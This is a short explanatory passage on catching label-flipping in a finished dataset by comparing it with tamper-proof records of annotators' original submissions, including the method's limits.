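A record of the original submissions is more reliable than any statistical test for catching someone who edits the finished dataset. If the project stores each label when the annotator submits it, in a place the attacker cannot change, comparing the two copies reveals every flip, even on a topic with a single pair. The comparison cannot detect false labels that annotators submitted themselves, and an insider who controls both copies can change both to match. A team that downloads a public dataset often has only the finished labels, so it would have to ask the publisher for the original records or collect new labels.
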